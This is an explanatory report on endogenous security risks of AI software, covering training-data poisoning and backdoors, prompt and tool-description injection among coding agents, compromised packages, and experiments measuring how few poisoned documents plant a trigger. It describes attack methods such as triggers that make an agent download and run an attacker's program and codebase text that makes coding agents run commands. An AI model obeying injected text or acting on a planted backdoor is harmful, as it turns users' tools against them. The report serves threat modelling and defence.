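# Endogenous Security Risks of AI Software: Poisoned Training Data, Errors That Spread Between Agents, and Misleading Feedback Loops

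## What endogenous security risks are

Endogenous security risks are security risks that arise from an AI system's own design, the way it learns, or the way information moves through it. Either an attacker or an accident can trigger them. Other AI risks come from outside the system, such as when a person uses a sound model to write phishing emails. The distinction matters to anyone who builds or assesses a system, because the people who run it can change the system itself but have little control over the world outside it.

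### A team of coding agents

Suppose a software company gives its routine programming to a team of AI agents. An agent is a model that can use tools to run programs, search the web or edit files, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. One agent researches by reading manuals and forum threads on the web, one writes the code, and one reviews it. Because the agents use one another's output, they form a multi-agent system. They also share a memory, a store of notes that they consult on later tasks. Every few months, the company retrains the model behind all three agents on the logs of their finished work.

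The developer of that model trained it in two stages. In pretraining, the model was trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of general writing and public code, which is how it learned Python. In post-training, the developer made it a useful agent, for instance by showing it well-handled bug reports and rewarding code that passed its tests. The company's retraining on logs is one more round of post-training.

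During a task, the model's training stays fixed and only its context changes. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including the company's instructions, the bug report, web pages, and messages from other agents. The model receives all of it as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from material it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing a command in, for example, a web page, so that the model wrongly obeys it.

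Suppose the training text includes many code samples in which one particular configuration line always appears next to a disabled security check. The model learns to associate the two. If somebody planted the samples, this is data poisoning, and the result may be a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. Here the trigger is the configuration line, and the model writes sound code in every test without it. If the samples got there by accident, from an old tutorial that hundreds of sites copied, the model learns the same association, but "pollution" is a better word for it than "poisoning".

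A different failure can occur without bad training data. The research agent misreads a manual and wrongly reports that a library function checks its input for malicious content. The writing agent therefore leaves the check out, and the reviewing agent, which has the same report in its context, approves the code. The review looks to the company like independent confirmation, but it relies on the same mistaken report.

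The mistake can persist after the task ends. The team stores the claim about the function in its memory, later tasks retrieve it, and the logs record those tasks as successes because the reviewing agent passed them. When the company retrains on the logs, the false claim becomes part of the model, where nobody can simply delete it. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data or signals that shape its later output. A video service creates the same kind of loop when it bases recommendations on what people watch, since its earlier recommendations influenced what they watched.

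### Side effects and "dark functions"

This field took the word "endogenous" from work on ordinary computer systems. In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, the Chinese engineer Jiangxing Wu (2022) observes that any hardware, software or algorithm has unintended side effects besides its basic function, some of them invisible, which Wu calls "dark functions". Once triggered, they can interfere with the function the designer wanted. These are what he means by endogenous security problems.

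In his examples, the flaw is closely tied to the function. Big-data analysis can discover unknown rules in a set of samples, so anyone who pollutes the samples can steer the result. A blockchain replaces the central bookkeeper with majority consensus, which gives no protection against a flaw in a commercial product that more than 51% of the market uses. In both cases, an engineer couldn't remove the weakness without changing the rest of the system. Similarly, in the coding team, a model's ability to learn from examples also lets it learn from bad ones, and an agent's ability to build on a colleague's reports also lets it build on false ones.

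Wu gives the term a narrow and a general sense. In the narrow sense, it covers only unintended side effects, vulnerabilities and natural failures. The general sense adds functions deliberately hidden from the user, such as backdoors and traps. The misread manual is a risk in the narrow sense, while the planted trigger counts only in the general sense. An assessor has to look for both kinds, but backdoors are harder to find than accidental flaws because their makers have usually designed them to survive testing.

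"Endogenous security" is also the name of a defence, so a paper with that name in its title may be about either the risks or the defence. Wu uses the term for protection that a system gets from its own structure rather than from a firewall or scanner added afterwards. He modelled it on the vertebrate immune system, which clears most invaders without previous exposure to them. He proposes a design called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), which runs several differently built versions of a component and compares their outputs.

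### Whether anyone can remove all the flaws

Wu thinks these flaws cannot be eliminated, either in theory or in engineering. He argues that vulnerabilities increase with the amount and complexity of code, and that supply chains are now too long for any one country to control every link, so someone could embed a backdoor at a link it doesn't control. Chance partly determines when and how someone discovers a flaw, so a system that looks safe today may not look safe tomorrow. He also says no effective method exists for eliminating design defects. Adding security tools doesn't solve the problem, because each tool brings flaws of its own (the reviewing agent in the coding team is an example). An outside attack can only work through a flaw inside its target. Wu concludes that, because flaws will always exist, engineers should build systems that tolerate them.

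This is sound practical advice, since a company whose system contains millions of lines of other people's code should plan for flaws that nobody has found yet. Wu also makes the stronger claim that eliminating flaws is impossible in theory, but he does not prove it. A statistical relation between code size and flaws describes averages, so it cannot show whether one small component can be free of a given flaw. Wu bases the theoretical claim on a premise from Hegel, that everything contains contradiction, and it is hard to see how anything about a particular program follows from that.

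The claim about methods is also less true than it was. In formal verification, a mathematical proof establishes that a program has some exactly stated property. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof eliminates a whole class of flaws, but only the class its stated property covers. The libraries the coding team relies on could benefit from such proofs. The model itself is harder to verify, because a requirement like "gives sound advice about code" is not exact enough to prove.

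Pessimism about learned models has better support than Wu's own argument. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any model by using a digital signature scheme, which lets one party sign a message while everyone else can only check the signature. Someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to detect the backdoor. For certain learning algorithms that work over random features, even full access to the weights and training data does not help. These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. They also address a different question from Wu's, since they show that some planted flaws are undetectable, not that every system has flaws.

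How far does this carry over to poisoned data? Less far than one might fear, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The malicious trainer above controls the training process, including its randomness, whereas someone who only poisons data has a narrower channel. Kaneko considers the hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and supposes that it enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, meaning the responses that the attacker pairs with the inputs. The argument then runs as follows:

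1. If training on some number of labelled examples installs the rule in the model, the training procedure has learned the rule from that many examples.
2. A defender who holds equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule.
3. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, then poisoning cannot install it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret key was a single position, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of triggers, and the theorem does not solve the separate problem of finding those triggers. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised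 against the secret. For the coding company, web text by unknown authors is mostly the case Kaneko covers, while a finished model from an unknown supplier is much closer to the undetectable case.

Wu uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities can be known, and uncertainty, where they cannot, and classes endogenous threats as uncertainty. This seems right for flaws that nobody has thought of, but it is too strong for known kinds. A developer can put a counted number of poisoned documents into a test run and observe what the model does, although the test cannot give a probability for the kinds of poison left out of it.

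### From ordinary software to learned models

The security problems of deep learning, the technique behind current language models, can be divided into "individual" problems, which arise from the learning algorithm, and "common" problems, which arise from the underlying software and hardware and affect any information system. One individual problem is that nobody can tell from a model's weights what it has learned, so faults are hard to locate. Another is that a model's only standard of correctness comes from its training data, so there is nothing else to check bad data against. For example, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users was producing a stream of profanity within 16 hours of its release.

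A company can use this division to predict what sort of repair it will need. A vulnerability in the program that loads the model is a common problem, and a patch will probably fix it. The learned association between a configuration line and a disabled check is an individual problem, and there is no line of code to patch. Errors that pass between agents don't fit neatly into either class, because they may come from how the company connected the agents, even when each agent works about as well as its developer promised and the platform is sound.

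Chinese policy uses a similar category. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. The inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, and the surrounding AI systems, and include poisoned training data and backdoors. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the September 2025 version kept both classes and added "derivative" risks, such as job replacement and pressure on energy supplies, along with five risk levels from low to extremely serious.

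The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its Chinese text calls the inherent risks 内生, "endogenous", and, much like Wu, describes technical flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities as unavoidable. Data poisoning now includes tampering with the documents, web sources and agent memories that a model reads after release. A separate entry on synthetic data covers developers repeatedly mixing unscreened model output into training sets, which makes the model lose rare information and accumulate errors. But TC260 classes the risks of agents, such as excessive permissions and contaminated memory, as application risks. The coding company's poisoning and retraining problems would therefore count as inherent, but much of what can go wrong among its agents would not. The inherent class also includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of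 chips, which are hard to describe as a flaw in software.

None of this binds developers directly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as guidance that China is likely to turn quickly into binding standards. It also points to the concern in version 2.0 that defects in an open model spread to everything built on it. Version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but in an interview published in China Daily as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

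### Attackers and inside causes

An attack usually needs both an attacker and a weakness to exploit, so for most of the risks in this report it would be a mistake to sort incidents into attacks for the security team and malfunctions for the engineers. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the risks of language models to the combination of internal complexity and external interaction.

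Endogenous and exogenous risks are hard to separate cleanly. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots and autonomous vehicles, distinguishes exogenous from endogenous vulnerabilities but needs an "inter-dimensional" class for cases such as a cyberattack that exploits a software flaw to take over a vehicle. It lists data poisoning among the exogenous attacks, while TC260 lists it among the inherent risks. Both choices are defensible, because an outsider plants the poisoned data but it has no effect until a training pipeline takes it in.

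In the coding team, each inside cause can lead to harm with an attacker or without one:

| Risk | Inside cause | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned or polluted training data | The model learns from text that nobody has checked | Someone publishes code samples that carry a trigger | Many sites copy an insecure tutorial |
| Errors passed between agents | Agents build on one another's messages without checking them | A web page injects a false instruction into the research agent's context | The research agent misreads a manual |
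| Misleading feedback loop | The company retrains on work that only its own agents have approved | Someone slips a false note into the shared memory | The reviewing agent passes faulty code and the log counts it as a success |

Fixing the internal cause helps prevent both the accident and the attack in the columns to its right, whereas catching one attacker makes the accident no less likely. The company still needs to consider attackers when it estimates how often harm will occur. Accidents reach a weak point only by chance, but an attacker looks for it and can return once an attack has worked. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low under attack.

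## Mapping where flaws can arise

An assessor's first task is to diagram the system's components and the information that flows between them, marking every point where untrusted material can change the system's behaviour. Material is untrusted if somebody outside the company can write or alter it. Security engineers have long done this for ordinary software and call it threat modelling. An AI system needs a more detailed diagram because a sentence that an ordinary program would only store can change what an agent does next.

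### Drawing the map

For an AI system the work has five steps:

1. List everything the system reads, runs or learns from: data sources, model files, software libraries, tools, memories, agents, and feedback signals such as test results.
2. Draw an arrow from each part to every part that reads its output. Messages between agents count, and so do files that one agent writes and another opens later.
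3. Beside each part, write what it may do, for example install software, run programs, send messages or approve work.
4. Mark the return paths, which are the arrows that lead back to an earlier point, such as notes that a later task retrieves. They can make a system drift over time, and they let an attack outlast the task in which it began.
5. Start from each source that an outsider can write to, follow the arrows forward, and mark everything the material can reach.

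Applied to the coding team, these steps give a table like this one:

| Component | Untrusted inputs | Permissions | Return paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Web pages, forum threads, tool descriptions | Search the web, write to memory | Later tasks retrieve its notes |
| Writing agent | Bug reports, research reports, memory notes | Edit files, install packages, run programs | Its code and logs go into retraining |
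| Reviewing agent | The new code, research reports, memory notes | Run tests, approve code | Its approval marks a log as a success |
| Shared memory | Notes from all three agents | None, but every agent reads it | Old notes shape new notes |
| Libraries and tool servers | New versions from outside maintainers | Whatever the program that loads or calls them allows | Packages stay in later builds |
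| Model | Public training text, the supplier's file, the team's logs | Acts through the agents | The company retrains it on the logs |

The most serious path here runs across rows. The writing agent's own row looks fairly safe because the agent never opens a web page, but it relies on the research agent's reports, which repeat what strangers wrote on the web. Someone who posts on a forum can therefore influence an agent that installs packages and runs programs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends judging such a path by its worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

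In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the attack surface into four layers that need different checks. For infrastructure, such as the programs that serve models, they match the installed versions against more than 1,400 vulnerability rules. Matching can't find unknown flaws in a tool's code, so they use a language model to audit the code. An agent's behaviour only shows when a tester interacts with it, and a model's resistance to misuse is measured by how often attacks succeed over many attempts. A clean infrastructure scan is therefore not evidence that the model resists misuse.

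### Frameworks, model files and libraries

A machine-learning framework is the software that does the numerical work of training and running a model. Much of it is written in languages that leave memory management to the programmer, so a malformed input can make the program write outside the memory it has reserved. The program may then crash, leak data or run an attacker's code. In 2021, the Chinese security company 360 examined seven frameworks and found more than 150 vulnerabilities.

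*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that covers the wider software around language models. It collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components. The most frequent flaw was code injection, in which a program runs outside text as code, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization followed with 22 each. Another 18 advisories described requests that could reach files outside the folder meant for them. All of these are old problems in ordinary software, and the study found no new class of coding flaw. It selected advisories by keyword, so 35 of them concern packages that have nothing to do with language models. It could count only reported flaws, so its numbers are a good guide to what an assessor should look for, but not to how many flaws remain.

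Unsafe deserialization can make a model file dangerous before anyone has asked the model a question. Deserializing turns a saved file or message back into the objects a program works with. Some formats, including the Python format in which developers long saved their models, let the file specify functions to call during this step, so loading the file can run its author's code. Shifat and colleagues cite a case in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Malware scanners help only partly. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that scanning models as they load produces many false alarms and misses. A format that stores only numbers prevents hidden code but not backdoors, which are in the numbers themselves. The map therefore needs two entries for a model file, one for code it might run and one for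 behaviour it might have learned.

The writing agent is also a source of flawed libraries. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that language models specify when they write code. Depending on the model, these choices exposed between 36.7% and 55.7% of tasks to known vulnerabilities. Between 72% and 91% of the distinct vulnerabilities were public before the model's training cutoff, so the models could in principle have avoided them. Some dated from 2007 and 2008 and affected versions that remain common in web text. This is a mild case of polluted training data. The coding team's map should therefore have an arrow from the writing agent to the list of libraries, with a check that doesn't rely on the model's memory.

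### Compromised packages

A library that was safe when last installed may be malicious the next time it is installed. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python developers install packages. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that they were live for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials and database passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives initial evidence that the attacker bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly.

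The company then strengthened its defences, but on 21 October, as LiteLLM (2026) reports, its own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces this to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. The attackers used it to steal access tokens and take over the pipeline. A customer who compared each release with the official release process might have caught the March versions but would have missed the October one, because a valid signature proves only that a file came from the holder of the signing key.

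A third incident shows why the map should list everything installed, including packages the program never uses. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents that gets about 41,000 downloads a week. Read (2026), of the security company Wiz, found in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program there imported the library. Both versions were gone from PyPI within an hour of the first upload, and the attackers captured at most 50 transmissions, although each could contain working credentials. The cause is unconfirmed. By contrast, the malicious Mistral AI package of May 2026 ran only when a program imported it.

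Such short windows are a reason to pin packages, which means fixing the exact version of each one and installing another only after a check. A company that always installs the newest version could have picked up any of these releases automatically. But pinning also delays repairs. After LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its gateway in 2026, attackers exploited it within 36 hours, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. The coding company needs a way to approve urgent fixes within hours, or pinning will leave it exposed to known flaws.

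### Tool servers and tool descriptions

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server offers the agent a set of functions, each with a plain-language description that the agent uses to choose among them. The server's code can have ordinary flaws. The descriptions can also contain instructions aimed at the model, a problem known as tool poisoning. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) attributes tool poisoning to agents reading tool descriptions as trusted context.

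*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a snapshot of the entire public MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers, and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner flagged high-severity flaws in 11.1% of these. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, judged 56% of them genuine, and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of the flawed servers accept requests from the network without checking who sent them. A server's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with its number of flaws.

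Padilla instead audited 414 live servers in July 2026. The audit found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a login standard that MCP treats as optional, and identified 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The 91.8% figure is far higher than Kraishan's because the two studies measured different things. Padilla tested only servers reachable from the internet and counted those without OAuth, while Kraishan searched source code for unsafe settings, including in servers that run on the user's own machine. A company about to connect its agents to a remote server should expect conditions closer to those Padilla found.

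Kraishan's scan found no tool poisoning, but it could detect only overt instructions, not disguised ones. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested poisoned tool descriptions on seven applications that connect models to tools, and the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. An assessor therefore learns little from knowing that a company uses the protocol and has to test the company's specific application.

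Even a thorough review can be out of date within a day. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had kept the same names while a description or destination changed. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it doesn't show changes in what a tool does. The map should list the reviewed host and version, and a change to either should trigger a new review.

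### Prompt injection

Most of the flaws above can be repaired once someone finds them. Prompt injection is different, and David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. A careless website pastes visitors' text into its instructions, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. The repair is to send the instruction and the visitor's text separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database can never interpret the text as an instruction. The gateway flaw that attackers exploited within 36 hours was an SQL injection, and Dholakia and Jaffer announced in *Security Update* that one new release had fixed it.

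A language model has no separate channel for instructions. Its context is one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can put labels around a web page, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model favour the developer's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not enforce a boundary. Filters that block known phrases are less effective because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

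David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that developers should try to reduce its likelihood and impact.

This makes prompt injection the clearest endogenous flaw of language models. The coding team wants its agents to follow the steps in a manual, and the same ability lets them follow a stranger's instructions. The argument applies to current models and does not rule out building one with a real boundary between instructions and data. David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will remain.

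The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, showed in July 2026 that text in an untrusted open-source codebase can make coding agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. Its researchers had asked the agents to check the codebase for security problems. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three different models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The products' existing safeguards did not stop it. The coding team's reviewing agent faces much the same risk whenever it examines outside code.

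AI Now concludes that organisations should not use agents in critical infrastructure or national security, and that human approval is an inadequate safeguard because people under time pressure stop reading what they approve. The demonstration partly supports this by proving that attackers can get in through the security review itself. It does not measure how often attacks succeed or establish that every other safeguard would fail. David C's rule is easier to apply. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it may be a poor use for a language model.

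Prompt injection can also exploit the ordinary flaws already mapped. An injected instruction might, for example, make an agent pass a dangerous value to a tool that fails to check it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that vulnerabilities in which a model plays a part are rated critical more often than either conventional flaws or other flaws in language-model software. Standard advisories tend to leave out the model's role because they record the coding error and have no field for the model's part in it. When Shifat and colleagues classified 100 advisories by hand, 20% involved agents with excessive permissions, 18% involved prompt injection, and 37% fell into more than one category. An assessor who searches a vulnerability database only by type of coding error will miss these combinations.

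### How maps go wrong

A common mistake is to leave an agent's memory off the map. The company will probably list its databases, but it may overlook the agent's saved notes, its summaries of earlier conversations, or a project file it reads at the start of every task. An instruction that enters one of these from a web page remains after the page is gone. It also looks more trustworthy there, because the next agent finds it among the team's own notes.

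Logs are easy to overlook as a source of flaws in training data because different people produce and use them. The engineers who run the agents treat logs as a record of finished work, while those who retrain the model treat them as data, and neither group may notice the connection. Logs can also contain more than anyone intended. In March 2026, LiteLLM discovered that one of its logging functions could record entire requests, including passwords and access keys in plain text, and send them to monitoring systems. A similar bug at the coding company could put such secrets into the next model's training data.

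The hardest mistake to avoid is trusting messages because they come from inside the system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that, in several multi-agent frameworks, a hostile web page or file could take control of the communication between agents and get them to run arbitrary code. Ordinary software can label data as untrusted and keep the label attached as the data moves. Ko and colleagues argue that this doesn't work with a language model, because it mixes everything in its context into each output, so nobody can tell which input a given sentence came from. Finding the origin is even harder if the agents belong to different companies, each with its own logs.

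The cautious rule is to treat the output of any agent that has read untrusted material as untrusted. In the coding team, this rule makes all three agents, the memory and, through the logs, the next version of the model untrusted. The map is still useful when nearly everything on it is untrusted, because permissions differ from one part to another. Although the company can't make the research agent's sources trustworthy, it can decide whether an agent that depends on them may install packages unsupervised.

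An assessor can test a finished map by placing a harmless, unique phrase in one input, such as a test web page, and later searching every memory, log and training file for it. If the phrase turns up somewhere the map shows no path to, the map is missing an arrow. The test only finds copied text, so it can miss content that an agent has paraphrased.

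## Measuring how much poisoned data a model can absorb

Developers who train a model on public text should expect some of it to be poisoned, so they need to know how much poisoned data the training pipeline can take in before the finished model behaves harmfully. This amount is the pipeline's immunity to poisoned data. A figure for immunity is meaningful only for a specified kind of poison, because a model may learn one planted behaviour from a few hundred documents and barely learn another from several thousand.

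Poisoned data can plant a targeted backdoor or lower a model's general quality, and the two effects need separate measurements. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. A general loss of quality makes the model slightly worse on ordinary text, with or without a trigger. A model can have a reliable backdoor and no measurable loss of quality, so testing for one reveals little about the other.

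### Designing the test

The basic method is to train several models that differ only in how much poisoned data they see. One trains on clean data, and the others train on the same data plus a known number of poisoned documents. All of them need the same architecture, training schedule and amount of training, or a difference in behaviour could have another cause.

The experimenter then varies the poison count, the poison rate and the size of the model. In a corpus of fixed size, count and rate rise together, so doubling the poison can't show which of them matters. To separate their effects, the experimenter has to keep the count fixed and change the amount of clean data.

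Each finished model is then tested on three sets of prompts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in several experiments. Prompts with the trigger measure the attack success rate. Prompts without it show whether the model still behaves normally. Near-trigger prompts, which contain a string that resembles the trigger, show how precisely the model has learned the condition. A precise backdoor is more worrying because ordinary testing is less likely to find it by accident. The clean model should also be tested on the triggered prompts, in case the trigger causes the behaviour without any poison.

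One training run per setting is too few, because two runs on the same data can give different results. Even a result of zero needs a margin of error, because if none of 1,000 triggered prompts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

The coding company can't afford to pretrain a model, but it can test its own retraining on logs. It could invent a configuration line, pair it with a harmless marker phrase, and add 0, 50, 100, 250 or 500 such examples to the real mix of logs. After the last training stage, it would check how often the line makes the model produce the phrase. It might find that 100 planted logs left the success rate below 1% in three runs, while 250 did not. That result would apply only to this kind of trigger, this mix and this training procedure, so any safety file that includes it should also state those conditions.

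### Poison count versus poison rate

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of training data they required. This made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a large model's corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether attacks depend on that share by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They trained the rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice that ratio. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained each configuration three times with different random seeds.

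The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers detected this using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is very high for random tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The share of poisoned text an attacker needed was therefore more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, although the number of documents was the same.

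The pattern held in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference to the attack's success.

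Souly and colleagues suggest a possible reason why clean data doesn't dilute the poison. Larger models are trained on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning runs used one model of fixed size. A rare trigger also hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on that text probably does little to undo what the model has learned to produce after the trigger.

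Clean training after the poison did help. In the language-switching experiment, the attack's success rate started near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Developers can't assume the last poisoned document will come early enough for this to help, since an attacker's documents will usually be scattered through the corpus.

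For a developer, the main consequence is that a limit stated as a rate allows more poisoned tokens as the corpus grows. Suppose a filter keeps poison below one token in a million. A corpus of 12 billion tokens could then contain up to 12,000 poisoned tokens, and one of 15 trillion could contain up to 15 million. Only the larger amount is enough for an attack like the one above.

#### When clean data strengthens the poison

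The count rule has an exception that matters for testing, because poisoned data can have no effect until ordinary data is added to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model had written the lists for a user called Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. A model can pick up a trait from such output even when the output doesn't show it, provided that both copies started out identical. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

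More training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. Clarke and colleagues suggest the following explanation:

1. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either one.
2. The task is a much larger part of each example than the name, so the smallest change that fits the data links the trait to the task. The effect then doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent.
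3. Clean lists show the same task without the trait. The model can now fit all the data only by linking the trait to the name.

They express this in a formula for the share of the trait that passes to the model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training tends to keep the model as it was. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the figure stays at 3%. This fits the experiment, in which replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero.

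This needn't contradict the earlier fine-tuning result, because Souly and colleagues always included as many refused harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned requests with it, so their training data contained the contrast from the start. The evidence for the stronger effect comes from small models, mostly with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, and nobody has shown it in pretraining. The situation is still realistic for the coding company, since poisoned logs from one customer's project might share a configuration line that thousands of similar clean logs lack. A test model trained on the suspicious logs alone may look harmless, so the test has to use the whole mix.

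### Backdoors that survive post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the post-training that models go through before users receive them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through both stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then post-trained the models as agents that operate a computer's command line. The models first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally earned rewards for completing tasks.

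The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. In the other, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. A user's own request can include such a path, so the attacker need not do anything after the model is released.

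With a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, success rose with model size:

| Model size | Company path, at least once in 32 tries | Company path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The poisoned agents produced the command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. Agents with clean pretraining never produced it, even with the trigger. The paths in the test did not appear in the poisoned data, so the agents had learned the general pattern.

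Hu and colleagues report success in 32 tries because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable, but it can overstate the risk of a single task, which was 50.9% for the largest agent. An assessor also cannot calculate one figure from the other. With the rare string, attacks on the largest agent succeeded in 1.8% of single tries. If every try had the same independent chance, about 44% of sets of 32 tries would include at least one success, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes cluster on certain prompts and in certain training runs, so a test needs many different prompts as well as many tries at each.

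Results also varied widely between runs with the same settings. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A developer who had seen only the lowest result might have judged the pipeline much safer than it was.

Testing only the pretrained model would have understated the danger. Before post-training, the largest models produced the planted command on an average of 30.2% of company-path prompts, again counting 32 tries, compared with 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training. The backdoor had been hard to see because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

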